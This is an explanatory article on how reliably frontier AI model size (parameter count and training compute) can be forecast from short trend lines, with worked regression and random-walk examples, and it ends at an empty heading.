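# Forecasting the size of frontier AI models from short trends: how reliable is it?

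## What is being forecast when people forecast model size?

AI systems such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network, which means feeding it text or images while a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the data better. Since about 2010 the leading developers have used far more computation for each new generation, and the growth has been regular enough that people try to forecast it. Forecasters usually plot the sizes of a few past models on a chart with a logarithmic axis, draw a straight line through them and extend it a year or two ahead. The forecasts mostly concern frontier models, which are at or near the largest size when they are released.

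"Size" can mean the number of adjustable numbers in the network (its parameter count) or the amount of arithmetic used to train it (its training compute). The two have grown at different rates and have sometimes moved in opposite directions, so nobody can check a forecast of "model size" unless it specifies which.

### Parameters and compute

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters. It is a dense model, which means that it uses all of them to process every token (a word or a fragment of a word). Many newer models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts of the network consist of many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. These models have a total parameter count, which includes every expert, and an active count, which includes only the parameters used for a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B,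 released in April 2025, is named for its 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

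Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

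For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. This gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also Epoch's figure. Using the total of 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an overestimate by more than a factor of ten.

This model has about a third more total parameters than GPT-3, which is five years older, but only one eighth as many active parameters. It took fifteen times as much compute to train. All three comparisons are correct, but a trend line through each measure would give a different forecast.

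Compute can also grow while the parameter count stays the same, because D, the number of training tokens, can increase. Meta's Llama 2-70B (July 2023) and Llama 3-70B (April 2024) both have about 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. Epoch estimates that training compute rose from 8.1 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly tenfold in nine months. Llama 3-70B used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-3, with less than half as many parameters.

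The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. It also uses compute, which a published total may or may not include, and this complication has grown with time.

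### Logarithmic charts and growth rates

Epoch's table gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and about a billion times as much, 5 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Nobody could see a trend across that range on a chart with a linear scale. If Grok 4's bar were a metre tall, GPT-4's (March 2023, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would be four centimetres, GPT-3's about half a millimetre, and AlexNet's a nanometre.

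A logarithmic axis solves the problem by plotting the exponent. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest known training run this way, so each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Equal distances represent equal ratios, so a quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line. But errors look small on such a chart. A forecast wrong by a factor of two misses by only 0.3 of a step, which is easy to overlook on a chart spanning nine steps, though it could mean using twice as many chips or spending twice as much.

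Authors report the slope of such a line in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, as a yearly growth factor, or as a doubling time, so readers have to convert between them. If the slope is s OOMs a year, the yearly growth factor is 10 to the power s, and the doubling time in months is about 3.6 divided by s. If the doubling time is T months, the yearly growth factor is 2 to the power 12/T. For example, fourfold growth a year is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months and the slope is about 0.6 OOMs a year.

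The best-known early figure came from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote in 2018 for OpenAI that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted lines to a larger dataset and found slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The table lists these rates and the two-year growth each implies.

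| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 133× |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 25× |
| Round figure for comparison | 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 16× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | 5.4× |
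| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× | 0.17 | 2.2× |

Leave out the pre-2010 row, which belongs to another era. The remaining rates still differ by a factor of about 25 after two years.

Converting between units can mislead in two ways. The first is rounding. Sevilla and colleagues give the slope for large-scale models as 0.4 OOMs a year, which taken literally means 6.3-fold growth over two years, while the doubling time gives 5.4-fold. The second is that uncertainty looks different in different units. For the same trend, they give an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months around a central doubling time of 10.1 months. The interval extends almost three times as far above the central value as below it, mainly because doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows without limit as the slope approaches zero.

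### Extending the line

Trend extrapolation, as used here, assumes that the logarithm of model size rises by a constant amount each year. The forecaster estimates that amount from past models and uses it to project size at a future date. The horizon is the time between the last data point and that date, and a short horizon is up to about two years.

The shortest possible trend has two points. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, training compute rose 68-fold on Epoch's estimates. Over those 2.8 years, growth averaged 0.65 OOMs a year, or about 4.5-fold annually. A forecaster who extended this line when GPT-4 came out would have predicted that the largest training run at the end of 2024 would use 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest model in Epoch's table at that date was still Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast would have been more than six times too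 high.

Seven weeks later, xAI released Grok 3. The forecast line had barely moved, reaching 3.9 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's trend table puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ and its separate list of very large models puts it at 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the forecast now fell between two estimates. The largest size so far stays flat for months and then jumps, so a smooth line drawn through the jumps will look badly wrong or very accurate depending on the day somebody checks it.

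Both numbers from that line are point forecasts, which are single values with no indication of how far off they might be. The likely error can't be estimated from two data points, because a straight line always passes exactly through both and leaves no scatter to measure. An interval forecast gives a range and a probability, such as a 90% chance that the largest run at a certain date will lie between two values. Such a range for a future observation is called a prediction interval, and the standard formulas make it very wide when there are few data points.

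A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the trend itself, and is easy to confuse with a prediction interval, which describes where an individual model is likely to fall. Epoch fitted a line to 428 notable models published since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Over two years, the ends of that interval imply 18-fold and 27-fold growth, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. Individual models vary far more. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and two days later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, for which Epoch estimates 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models are in the table behind the regression, and their training compute differs by a factor of more than 160. Restricting the data to the largest models removes much of this spread, but also most of the data. The interval of 4.3 to 5.2 is far too narrow to use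 as bounds on the size of next year's biggest model.

### Who uses these forecasts

Regulators have the most direct need for these forecasts, because several laws use training compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A fixed threshold covers more models as frontier models use more compute. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵, and by about mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. Grok 3 was the first to pass 10²⁶, not quite two years after GPT-4. Lawmakers therefore need a forecast of model size to know what a threshold will cover in a few years, and Epoch has published projected model counts up to 2030 for this purpose.

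Data-centre planners face a similar problem. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so anyone who starts building today is building for models that do not exist yet. By the time the site opened, the largest training run would be 25 times bigger if it grew fivefold a year, or about five times bigger if it grew 2.3-fold. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 one Microsoft site in Wisconsin could complete more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, or almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, a company may well use that capacity for experiments and serving customers instead of one enormous run.

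Forecasters of AI capabilities use compute because they can count it. Sevilla and colleagues treat it as a measurable proxy for progress in the field because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure, he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some powerful models. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of training compute would poorly predict what the models can do.

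### The largest known training run

Grok 4 has the largest published estimate of training compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run in an undated overview that links to polling data from July 2026. The overview may be out of date, since the data centre it lists as the world's largest has less than half the capacity of the one on the November dashboard. Still, the largest published estimate is for a model from July 2025, so a forecaster working in December 2026 has to start from a data point seventeen months old.

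Larger runs may have taken place since. The leading companies mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged, so outsiders have to guess. In a LessWrong thread on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that an Anthropic model due to begin pretraining in January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He had previously expected a frontier model of that year to use 6 × 10²⁷, counted in lower-precision operations.

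## How wide should the interval be when there are only a few points?

Trend lines for frontier models usually have few points because the companies that train the largest models publish so little. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for estimates of training compute for 27 closed systems (models whose developers do not release the weights) and found none for 19 of them, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The well-known published trends also use few points. Amodei and Hernandez had 15 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues had 16 for their main estimate of the large-scale trend. Someone drawing the line from memory will probably use three or four.

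A standard regression formula gives the prediction interval around a fitted trend line. Suppose there is one model a year, individual models typically miss the line by a factor of two, and the trend continues unchanged. With five points, the 95% interval for the following year extends a factor of about 24 above and below the forecast. With ten points, the factor is about 7. With three, it is about nine million, which is too wide to be useful.

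### The formula, term by term

Let y be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size and x its release date in years. The forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the level and slope that make the squared vertical misses as small as possible in total. The height of the line at a future date x₀ is the point forecast, ŷ. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a lesson from an online statistics course, gives the interval around it, which in slightly rearranged form is:

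ŷ ± t(n−2) · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The scatter, s, measures how far individual models lie from the line. To calculate it from n points, the forecaster squares each model's vertical distance from the line, adds up the squares, divides by n − 2 and takes the square root. The divisor is n − 2 because two quantities, the line's level and slope, are estimated from the same data. An s of 0.3 orders of magnitude means that a typical model is about twice or half the size on the line.

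The square root contains three terms. The 1 represents the new model's scatter around the true line. More past data can't remove this term, because even a forecaster who knew the line exactly would not know whether the next model would land above or below it.

The term 1/n represents error in the level of the line. If the few models in the sample all happen to be slightly large for their dates, the whole line sits too high. This error shrinks quickly as points are added, and with five points the term adds only 0.2.

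The last term represents error in the slope. Here x̄ is the average date of the past models, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances in time from that average. An error in the slope moves the line very little near the average date and more at dates further away, so it has a large effect on a forecast, which always lies beyond the end of the data. For five yearly points and a forecast one year past the last, x₀ is three years from the average date and Sxx is 10, so the term is 9/10, almost as large as the term for the new model's scatter. It falls to 0.37 with ten yearly points and rises to 2 with three.

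Sxx depends on the time that the points span as well as on their number. If five models are released three months apart, spanning one year, and the forecast is for one year past the last, the slope term rises from 0.9 to 3.6. With the same scatter of 0.3 OOM, the interval widens from a factor of 24 to about 120. Adding more releases from the same few months is therefore a poor substitute for a longer record.

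In a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, training compute for all notable models from 2010 to May 2024 grew 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, the central estimate was similar, at 4.4-fold, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch also fitted lines with a bend, requiring at least ten models on each side, and checked the fit by randomly resampling the data many times. In some samples the best bend came as late as October 2023, which left about seven months of models to determine the recent slope. The 90% interval for recent growth ran from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year. The upper bound is implausibly high because ten points within a few months can fit almost any slope.

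### What the t multiplier does

The remaining factor, t(n−2), comes from Student's t distribution. If the true scatter were known, the multiplier for a 95% interval would be 1.96. But the forecaster has to estimate the scatter from the same few points as the line. If those points happen to lie closer to the line than such models usually do, the estimate will be too low and the interval too narrow. If the misses are normally distributed, the chance of underestimating the scatter by half or more is about 38% with three points, 14% with five and 2% with ten. The t multiplier widens the interval to make up for this, and is 12.7 for three points and 3.2 for five.

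The table gives the 95% interval for a forecast one year past the last point, when the points are one year apart. The final column assumes the points have a measured scatter of 0.3 OOM.

| Number of points | t multiplier | Square root | Half-width, in units of s | Factor either way if s = 0.3 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 1.83 | 23 | 9 million |
| 4 | 4.30 | 1.58 | 6.8 | 110 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1.45 | 4.6 | 24 |
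| 6 | 2.78 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.21 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.9 |

Suppose a line fitted to five points predicts a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP next year. The 95% interval is then so wide that a planner could have guessed it without the line. It goes from about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the training compute of GPT-4, to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly fifty times that of Grok 4.

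Going from three points to five narrows the interval enormously, and going from five to ten cuts the factor from 24 to 7. Points beyond ten narrow it only a little. The last row shows the limit with unlimited data and a perfectly known line, where the 95% range for the next model would still extend almost a factor of four above and below the forecast.

The figure of nine million depends heavily on the choice of a 95% interval, because the t distribution for three points has extremely long tails. At the same scatter, the 50% interval for three points is only a factor of 3.5 either way, the 80% interval is a factor of 49, and the 90% interval is a factor of about 2,900. For ten points, the factors are 1.8, 3.2 and 4.7. A three-point line may therefore be a reasonable basis for a best guess, but it provides very little information about how large the error could be in bad cases.

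Using 1.96 regardless of the number of points makes the interval too narrow. With three points, the interval looks far more sensible, extending about a factor of 12 either way, but it will contain the outcome about 70% of the time instead of 95% if all the other assumptions hold. The figure is about 86% with five points and about 91% with ten.

A forecaster can justifiably use a smaller multiplier by estimating the scatter from a larger set of similar models and using the three or five points only to fit the line. If the scatter in that larger set is 0.3 OOM, the three-point interval falls to a factor of about 12 and the five-point interval to about 7. This method also assumes that the models used to fit the line have the same scatter as the larger set.

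### How much do frontier models scatter?

Everything in the table scales with s, so the choice of 0.3 OOM needs checking. Published trend estimates seldom give the scatter directly, but one can often calculate it from what they do give.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted a line to 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The slope was 4.8-fold a year and the R² was 0.91, so the line accounts for 91% of the variance in log compute. If we assume the release dates were spread evenly from 2020 to mid-2025, growth along the line would by itself give the models' training compute a standard deviation of about 1.06 OOM. The remaining 9% of the variance then corresponds to a scatter of about 0.34 OOM around the line. Uneven release dates would change this figure somewhat.

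The same calculation works for an older set of 19 large-scale models from 2016 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to these models and reported an R² of 0.66 and a doubling time of 10.7 months, which together imply a scatter of about 0.45 OOM. The large-scale trend looked slower than the trend in ordinary models, but they noted that with so little data the difference might be noise.

Epoch published an error for each fit in its 2024 analysis but didn't state which logarithm it used. For models in the running top ten by compute from 2010 to May 2024, the mean squared error of a simple exponential trend was 0.74, or 0.53 without two outliers, the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The square roots, 0.86 and 0.73, are in orders of magnitude (OOM) if Epoch used base-10 logarithms. If it used natural logarithms, dividing by 2.3 converts them to 0.37 and 0.32 OOM, and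 the forecaster's interval would be less than half as wide on a log chart.

Epoch's published growth rates help show whether its errors are in base-10 or natural-log units, because the width of a slope's confidence interval depends on the scatter. For all notable models, Epoch had 333 compute estimates, a mean squared error of 3.27 and a 90% interval on growth of 3.67 to 4.62 times a year, or about 0.05 OOM a year either side. If the dates were spread evenly over the period, errors in base-10 units would give an interval of about 0.04 either side, and errors in natural-log units about 0.02. The errors are therefore almost certainly in base 10, which means the top-ten models scatter by 0.73 to 0.86 OOM. Much of that scatter must come from fitting one straight line to fourteen years of data, since Epoch found that frontier growth slowed around 2018.

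The next table repeats the one-year forecast with these values in place of the round 0.3.

| Set of models | Scatter (OOM) | 95% factor, five yearly points | 95% factor, ten yearly points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five language models, 2020–2025 | 0.34 | 37 | 9 |
| Large-scale models, 2016–2022 | 0.45 | 120 | 18 |
| Top-ten models without the AlphaGo outliers, 2010–2024 | 0.73 | 2,300 | 110 |

A scatter of 0.3 is thus somewhat optimistic for models near the frontier. Part of this scatter comes from error in the size estimates rather than real variation between models. Even the records that Epoch AI labels "Confident" in its database are accurate only to within a factor of three, or 0.48 OOM.

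### A worked example: GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-1 on 11 June 2018, GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. Each was far bigger than the last, and on a log chart the three form what looks like a perfect line. Suppose somebody had used this line in mid-2020 to forecast the parameter count of OpenAI's flagship model on 15 March 2023, the date Epoch lists for GPT-4.

| Model | Years since GPT-1 | Parameters | log₁₀ of parameters | Height of fitted line |
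|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0 | 117 million | 8.068 | 8.072 |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 1.5 billion | 9.176 | 9.170 |
| GPT-3 | 1.96 | 175 billion | 11.243 | 11.245 |

The slope is 1.62 OOM a year, or 41-fold annual growth. The line is within 1.5% of all three models, and R² is above 0.9999. The scatter is s = 0.0079 OOM, less than 1/40 of the value for top-five language models.

GPT-4's date is 4.76 years after GPT-1, where the line predicts a log₁₀ parameter count of 15.76, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ parameters (six quadrillion). The average date of the three models is 0.88 years after GPT-1, and Sxx is 1.99, so the terms under the square root are 1 for the new model's scatter, 0.33 for the level and 7.57 for the slope. They total 8.90, and the root is 2.98. The slope term is by far the largest because the forecast reaches 2.8 years past data that span only two years. The half-width is 12.7 × 0.0079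 × 2.98, or 0.30 OOM. The 95% interval is a factor of two either way, from about 3 to 12 quadrillion parameters.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. By that figure, the forecast was about 3,200 times too high, and even the bottom of the interval was about 1,600 times too high. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure, but it would have to be about 1,600 times too low for GPT-4's true size to fall within the interval.

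The interval is narrow because the three points happen to lie almost on a line, so the multiplier of 12.7 was applied to scatter close to zero. The width also depends on how GPT-2's size is rounded. The table gives 1.5 billion parameters, which could stand for anything between 1.45 and 1.55 billion. At 1.467 billion, all three points would lie exactly on one line and the interval would have no width. At 1.55 billion, the factor would be a little over five. Dating the models by month instead of by day gives a factor of 1.3. Because the width changes this much with the third digit of one input, it does not measure anything about the future of AI models.

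The high R² doesn't show that the forecast is precise either. R² compares the scatter with the total rise, which was more than three orders of magnitude over these two years. If the three models had scattered around the trend by an ordinary 0.3 orders of magnitude, the chart would have looked much the same and R² would still have been about 0.98, but the 95% interval for March 2023 would have stretched from about 25,000 to 10²⁷ parameters.

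The interval has its stated probability only under certain conditions. The main one, given in *Prediction Intervals*, a set of notes for actuaries, is that the additional observation follows the same linear model as the sample. *Prediction and Robustness*, from another statistics course, warns that the data provide no evidence that a linear relationship continues outside the range of dates observed, and recommends avoiding extrapolation whenever possible. Every forecast of model size is an extrapolation, so a forecaster cannot take that advice, but should at least notice that the formula has no term for a change in the trend.

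In this case the trend did change. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the parameter count grew about tenfold in 2.8 years, or 2.3-fold a year, after growing 41-fold a year before. A trend that bent the day after GPT-3's release would have produced exactly the same three points as one that never bent. (Parameter counts at the frontier then fell, which no version of this line would have predicted.)

The scatter also has to be typical, and three points give only one independent measurement of it. If flagship models really scatter by 0.34 OOM, three of them will line up this closely about one time in fifty. Chance could still be the explanation, especially since people tend to notice and circulate charts whose points line up. Or OpenAI may have planned each model as a fixed multiple of the last, in which case the small scatter was real for as long as the plan lasted. We can't tell from the data which explanation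 is right.

The formula also assumes that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. If a delay or a change of plan carries over into later models, the deviations accumulate and the interval should be even wider.

### The same exercise with training compute

Training compute has grown more regularly than parameter counts, so it makes a fairer test. Epoch estimates training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. A line fitted to these three points rises 4.3-fold a year and reaches 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026, one year after Grok 4. The scatter around the line is 0.06 orders of magnitude, but the 95% interval for the forecast is a factor of 16 either way, from 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

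Adding two record-holders from the years between, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3, barely changes the forecast, which is now 2.4 × 10²⁷, but narrows the interval to a factor of 1.6. That uses the lower of Epoch's two estimates for Grok 3, and the higher one gives a factor of 2.5. Both are far below the factor of 24 in the table because these five models scatter by only 0.05 to 0.1 OOM.

The narrow five-point intervals don't show that five points are enough. The five are record-holders picked in hindsight, and the list leaves out every model that fell short of a record, as well as the records set between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Their scatter shows how evenly these records were spaced, but gives little indication of how far the largest model on a given future date may lie from the line. Grok 4 still had the largest published estimate a year later, and that estimate was well below the bottom of both five-point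 intervals. Unless some company had finished a much larger run without disclosing it, both intervals missed within a year. The factor-of-16 interval from three points did include Grok 4's estimate, but it was too wide to rule out much.

### Confidence interval and prediction interval

The formula also shows why the confidence interval of a growth rate is too narrow to serve as a range for the next model. The growth rate is the slope of the line, and its confidence interval, the slope plus or minus t · s/√Sxx, narrows towards zero width as the data accumulate. The prediction interval also includes the scatter of the new observation, the 1 under the square root, which does not shrink with more data. Penn State notes that this term is the only difference between the formulas for the prediction interval and for the confidence interval of the line's height at a given date.

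Epoch AI finds fivefold yearly growth for frontier language models, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Multiplying the trend's current level by four and by six does not give a 90% range for next year's model size. We can calculate that range using the scatter of 0.34 OOM and the 42 models from Epoch's fit to top-five language models, again assuming evenly spread dates.

| Horizon | Central forecast | Range from the growth rate alone | 90% prediction interval for one top-five model |
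|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5× current trend level | 4× to 6× | 1.2× to 21× |
| Two years | 25× | 16× to 36× | 6× to 110× |

At one year, the top of the correct interval is about 17 times the bottom, while the top of the mistaken one is 1.5 times the bottom. With 42 points the line itself is well determined, so nearly all of the correct interval's width at one year comes from the scatter of individual models around the line. Collecting more models makes the mistake worse, because the confidence interval on the growth rate narrows and looks more authoritative while the next model remains about as hard to predict as before.

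With few points, even the confidence interval for the trend is wide. In a footnote to the 2024 analysis, Epoch fitted a line to OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone and got growth of 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6. Epoch called this "an incredibly noisy trend" because it included only five models, and preferred an estimate from a broader sample of OpenAI's models, which was 5.3-fold with an interval of 2.5 to 10.2. Over two years, the ends of the five-model interval compound to 16-fold and 3,900-fold growth. These bounds apply only to the trend and don't account for how far an individual model may fall from it.

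Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, calls its ranges 90% prediction intervals in one passage and a 90% confidence interval in another. "Prediction interval" is correct because the ranges are for future counts, and the inconsistency does no harm here. But elsewhere, a "90% confidence interval" for a growth rate means something much narrower, and readers can't tell that from the term alone.

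Experienced users of statistics, too, confuse the precision of an estimate with the spread of outcomes. Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, showed 257 academic economists the results of a simple regression in one of several formats and asked them about individual outcomes. For one question, the economists were given the 95% confidence interval for the slope, 0.936 to 1.067, and had to estimate the probability that a person with x = 1 would have an outcome above 0.936. Someone who takes the interval for a range of outcomes will answer about 97.5%. The correct answer has to allow for the scatter of individuals around the line, which accounted for half of all the variation in that example. Many of the economists left it out and so underestimated the uncertainty. Zhang, Heck and colleagues, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised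 experiments on the same confusion and found it even among experts.

Soyer and Hogarth blame the way researchers report regressions. They reviewed 441 articles from four leading economics journals. Of those with regression results, fewer than one in ten stated the standard deviation of the residuals, the s in the formula above. Adding a graph to the usual table of statistics did not help their respondents much, but those who received only the graph, with every data point on it, gave substantially more accurate answers.

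## Does a short horizon make the forecast safe?

People usually defend a one-year forecast by saying that not much can change in a year. The strength of this defence depends on what happens after a model lands off the trend. If the next model returns to the trend, forecasts miss by about the same amount at any horizon. If the deviation persists and the next one adds to it, errors start small and grow with the horizon.

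### Two models of the same points

The regression interval in the previous section assumes a fixed line with independent scatter. If y is the logarithm of size in year t, a is the starting level, μ is the yearly growth and e is the scatter, then:

y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

An unusually long training run might cause this kind of deviation. The resulting model would be larger than the trend predicts, but the long run wouldn't make the next model any larger.

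The alternative is a random walk with drift. Each year's value starts from the previous one and adds an average step, called the drift, and a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Shocks to the size of frontier models accumulate. If a company builds a bigger data centre than the trend implied, it still has that data centre when it trains its next model, so the deviation carries over.

Suppose the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly, and the scatter around the fixed line and the yearly shock in the random walk both have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. With the fixed line, the 95% range is a factor of 3.9 either way at every horizon. With the random walk, if shocks arrive evenly through the year, the factor is 1.5 at one month, 2.6 at six months, 3.9 at one year, 6.8 at two years and 15 at four. A short horizon therefore helps only if size follows something like a random walk, and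 in this example the random walk's range is narrower than the fixed line's only for forecasts of less than a year.

The point forecasts also differ when the latest value lies off the line. The line fitted earlier to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 reached 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026, but the largest published estimate was still Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. Somebody who believes in the fixed line would expect the industry to catch up with it and forecast about 10²⁸ for July 2027, nearly twenty times the current record. Somebody who believes in the random walk would expect no catch-up, add a year of growth to 5 × 10²⁶ and forecast about 2.1 × 10²⁷. If both re-estimate the trend with the flat year included, their forecasts fall to 3.5 × 10²⁷ and 1.7 × 10²⁷, which still differ by a factor of two.

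A long series of data can show whether a fixed line or a random walk is the right model. With a fixed line, an unusually large increase tends to precede a small one, as the series returns to the line, while in a random walk successive changes are unrelated. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had short series of technology costs, many with only 15 or 20 yearly values. They judged most of the series much too short for the standard test, so three to ten AI models are far too few to settle the question. They also found that the random walk gave more accurate cost forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

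### Where the forecast error comes from

Farmer and Lafond also give a formula for how far a random-walk forecast is likely to miss. The forecaster has m + 1 yearly values, and so m yearly changes, and estimates the drift as the average of these changes. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times this drift to the latest value.

The actual value will be the latest value, plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting the forecast from this leaves two sources of error:

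error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the τ new shocks

Let K be the standard deviation of one year's shock. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the new shocks have a total variance of τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks cause the error in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two are independent and their variances also add:

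variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, so the interval uses Student's t distribution, as with the regression line, but now with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval's half-width is the t multiplier times the estimated K times √(τ + τ²/m).

With six yearly values (m = 5), the 95% multiplier is 2.78. At one year, the square-root term is √1.2 ≈ 1.10, so the interval's half-width is 3.0 times the typical yearly shock. At two years, the term is √2.8 ≈ 1.67 and the half-width is 4.6 times the shock. If the shock is 0.3 orders of magnitude, the interval extends a factor of 8 above and below the forecast at one year and a factor of 25 at two.

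The next table compares these intervals with those from the regression formula, for yearly points and a measured spread of 0.3 OOM in each case.

| Number of points | Fixed line, one year | Fixed line, two years | Random walk, one year | Random walk, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 million | 1.6 billion | 47,000 | 42 million |
| 5 | 24 | 40 | 12 | 45 |
| 6 | 14 | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 12 |

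At one year, the random walk gives a narrower interval than the fitted line, because its forecast starts from the latest value and doesn't require estimating the height of a line. With five or more points, the random walk's interval is wider than the line's by the second year.

The comparison makes the random walk look slightly better than it should, because 0.3 OOM is the scatter around the line in the regression but the standard deviation of yearly changes in the random walk. If model sizes really scatter independently around a line by 0.3 OOM, the change from one year to the next has a standard deviation of 0.42 OOM, because both years' scatter contributes. A forecaster who measured that 0.42 from five points and put it into the random-walk formula would get a factor of 32 at one year, wider than the regression's 24.

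The variance formula also shows that whether a horizon is short depends on how much data the forecast uses. New shocks contribute τ to the variance and error in the drift contributes τ²/m, so the two are equal when τ = m. With five yearly changes, error in the drift accounts for one sixth of the variance at one year, 29% at two years and half at five. Three yearly points give only two changes, so a two-year horizon is already long, with error in the drift accounting for half the variance. With ten years of data, the same horizon is fairly short.

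Treating parameter counts as a random walk would not have fixed the earlier forecast of GPT-4's size, which was based on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The growth rates from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and from GPT-2 to GPT-3 were almost identical, so the estimated shock is only about 0.015 orders of magnitude a year. This widens the 95% interval only from a factor of two to a factor of three, but the forecast was about 3,200 times too high.

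### Only two points determine the drift

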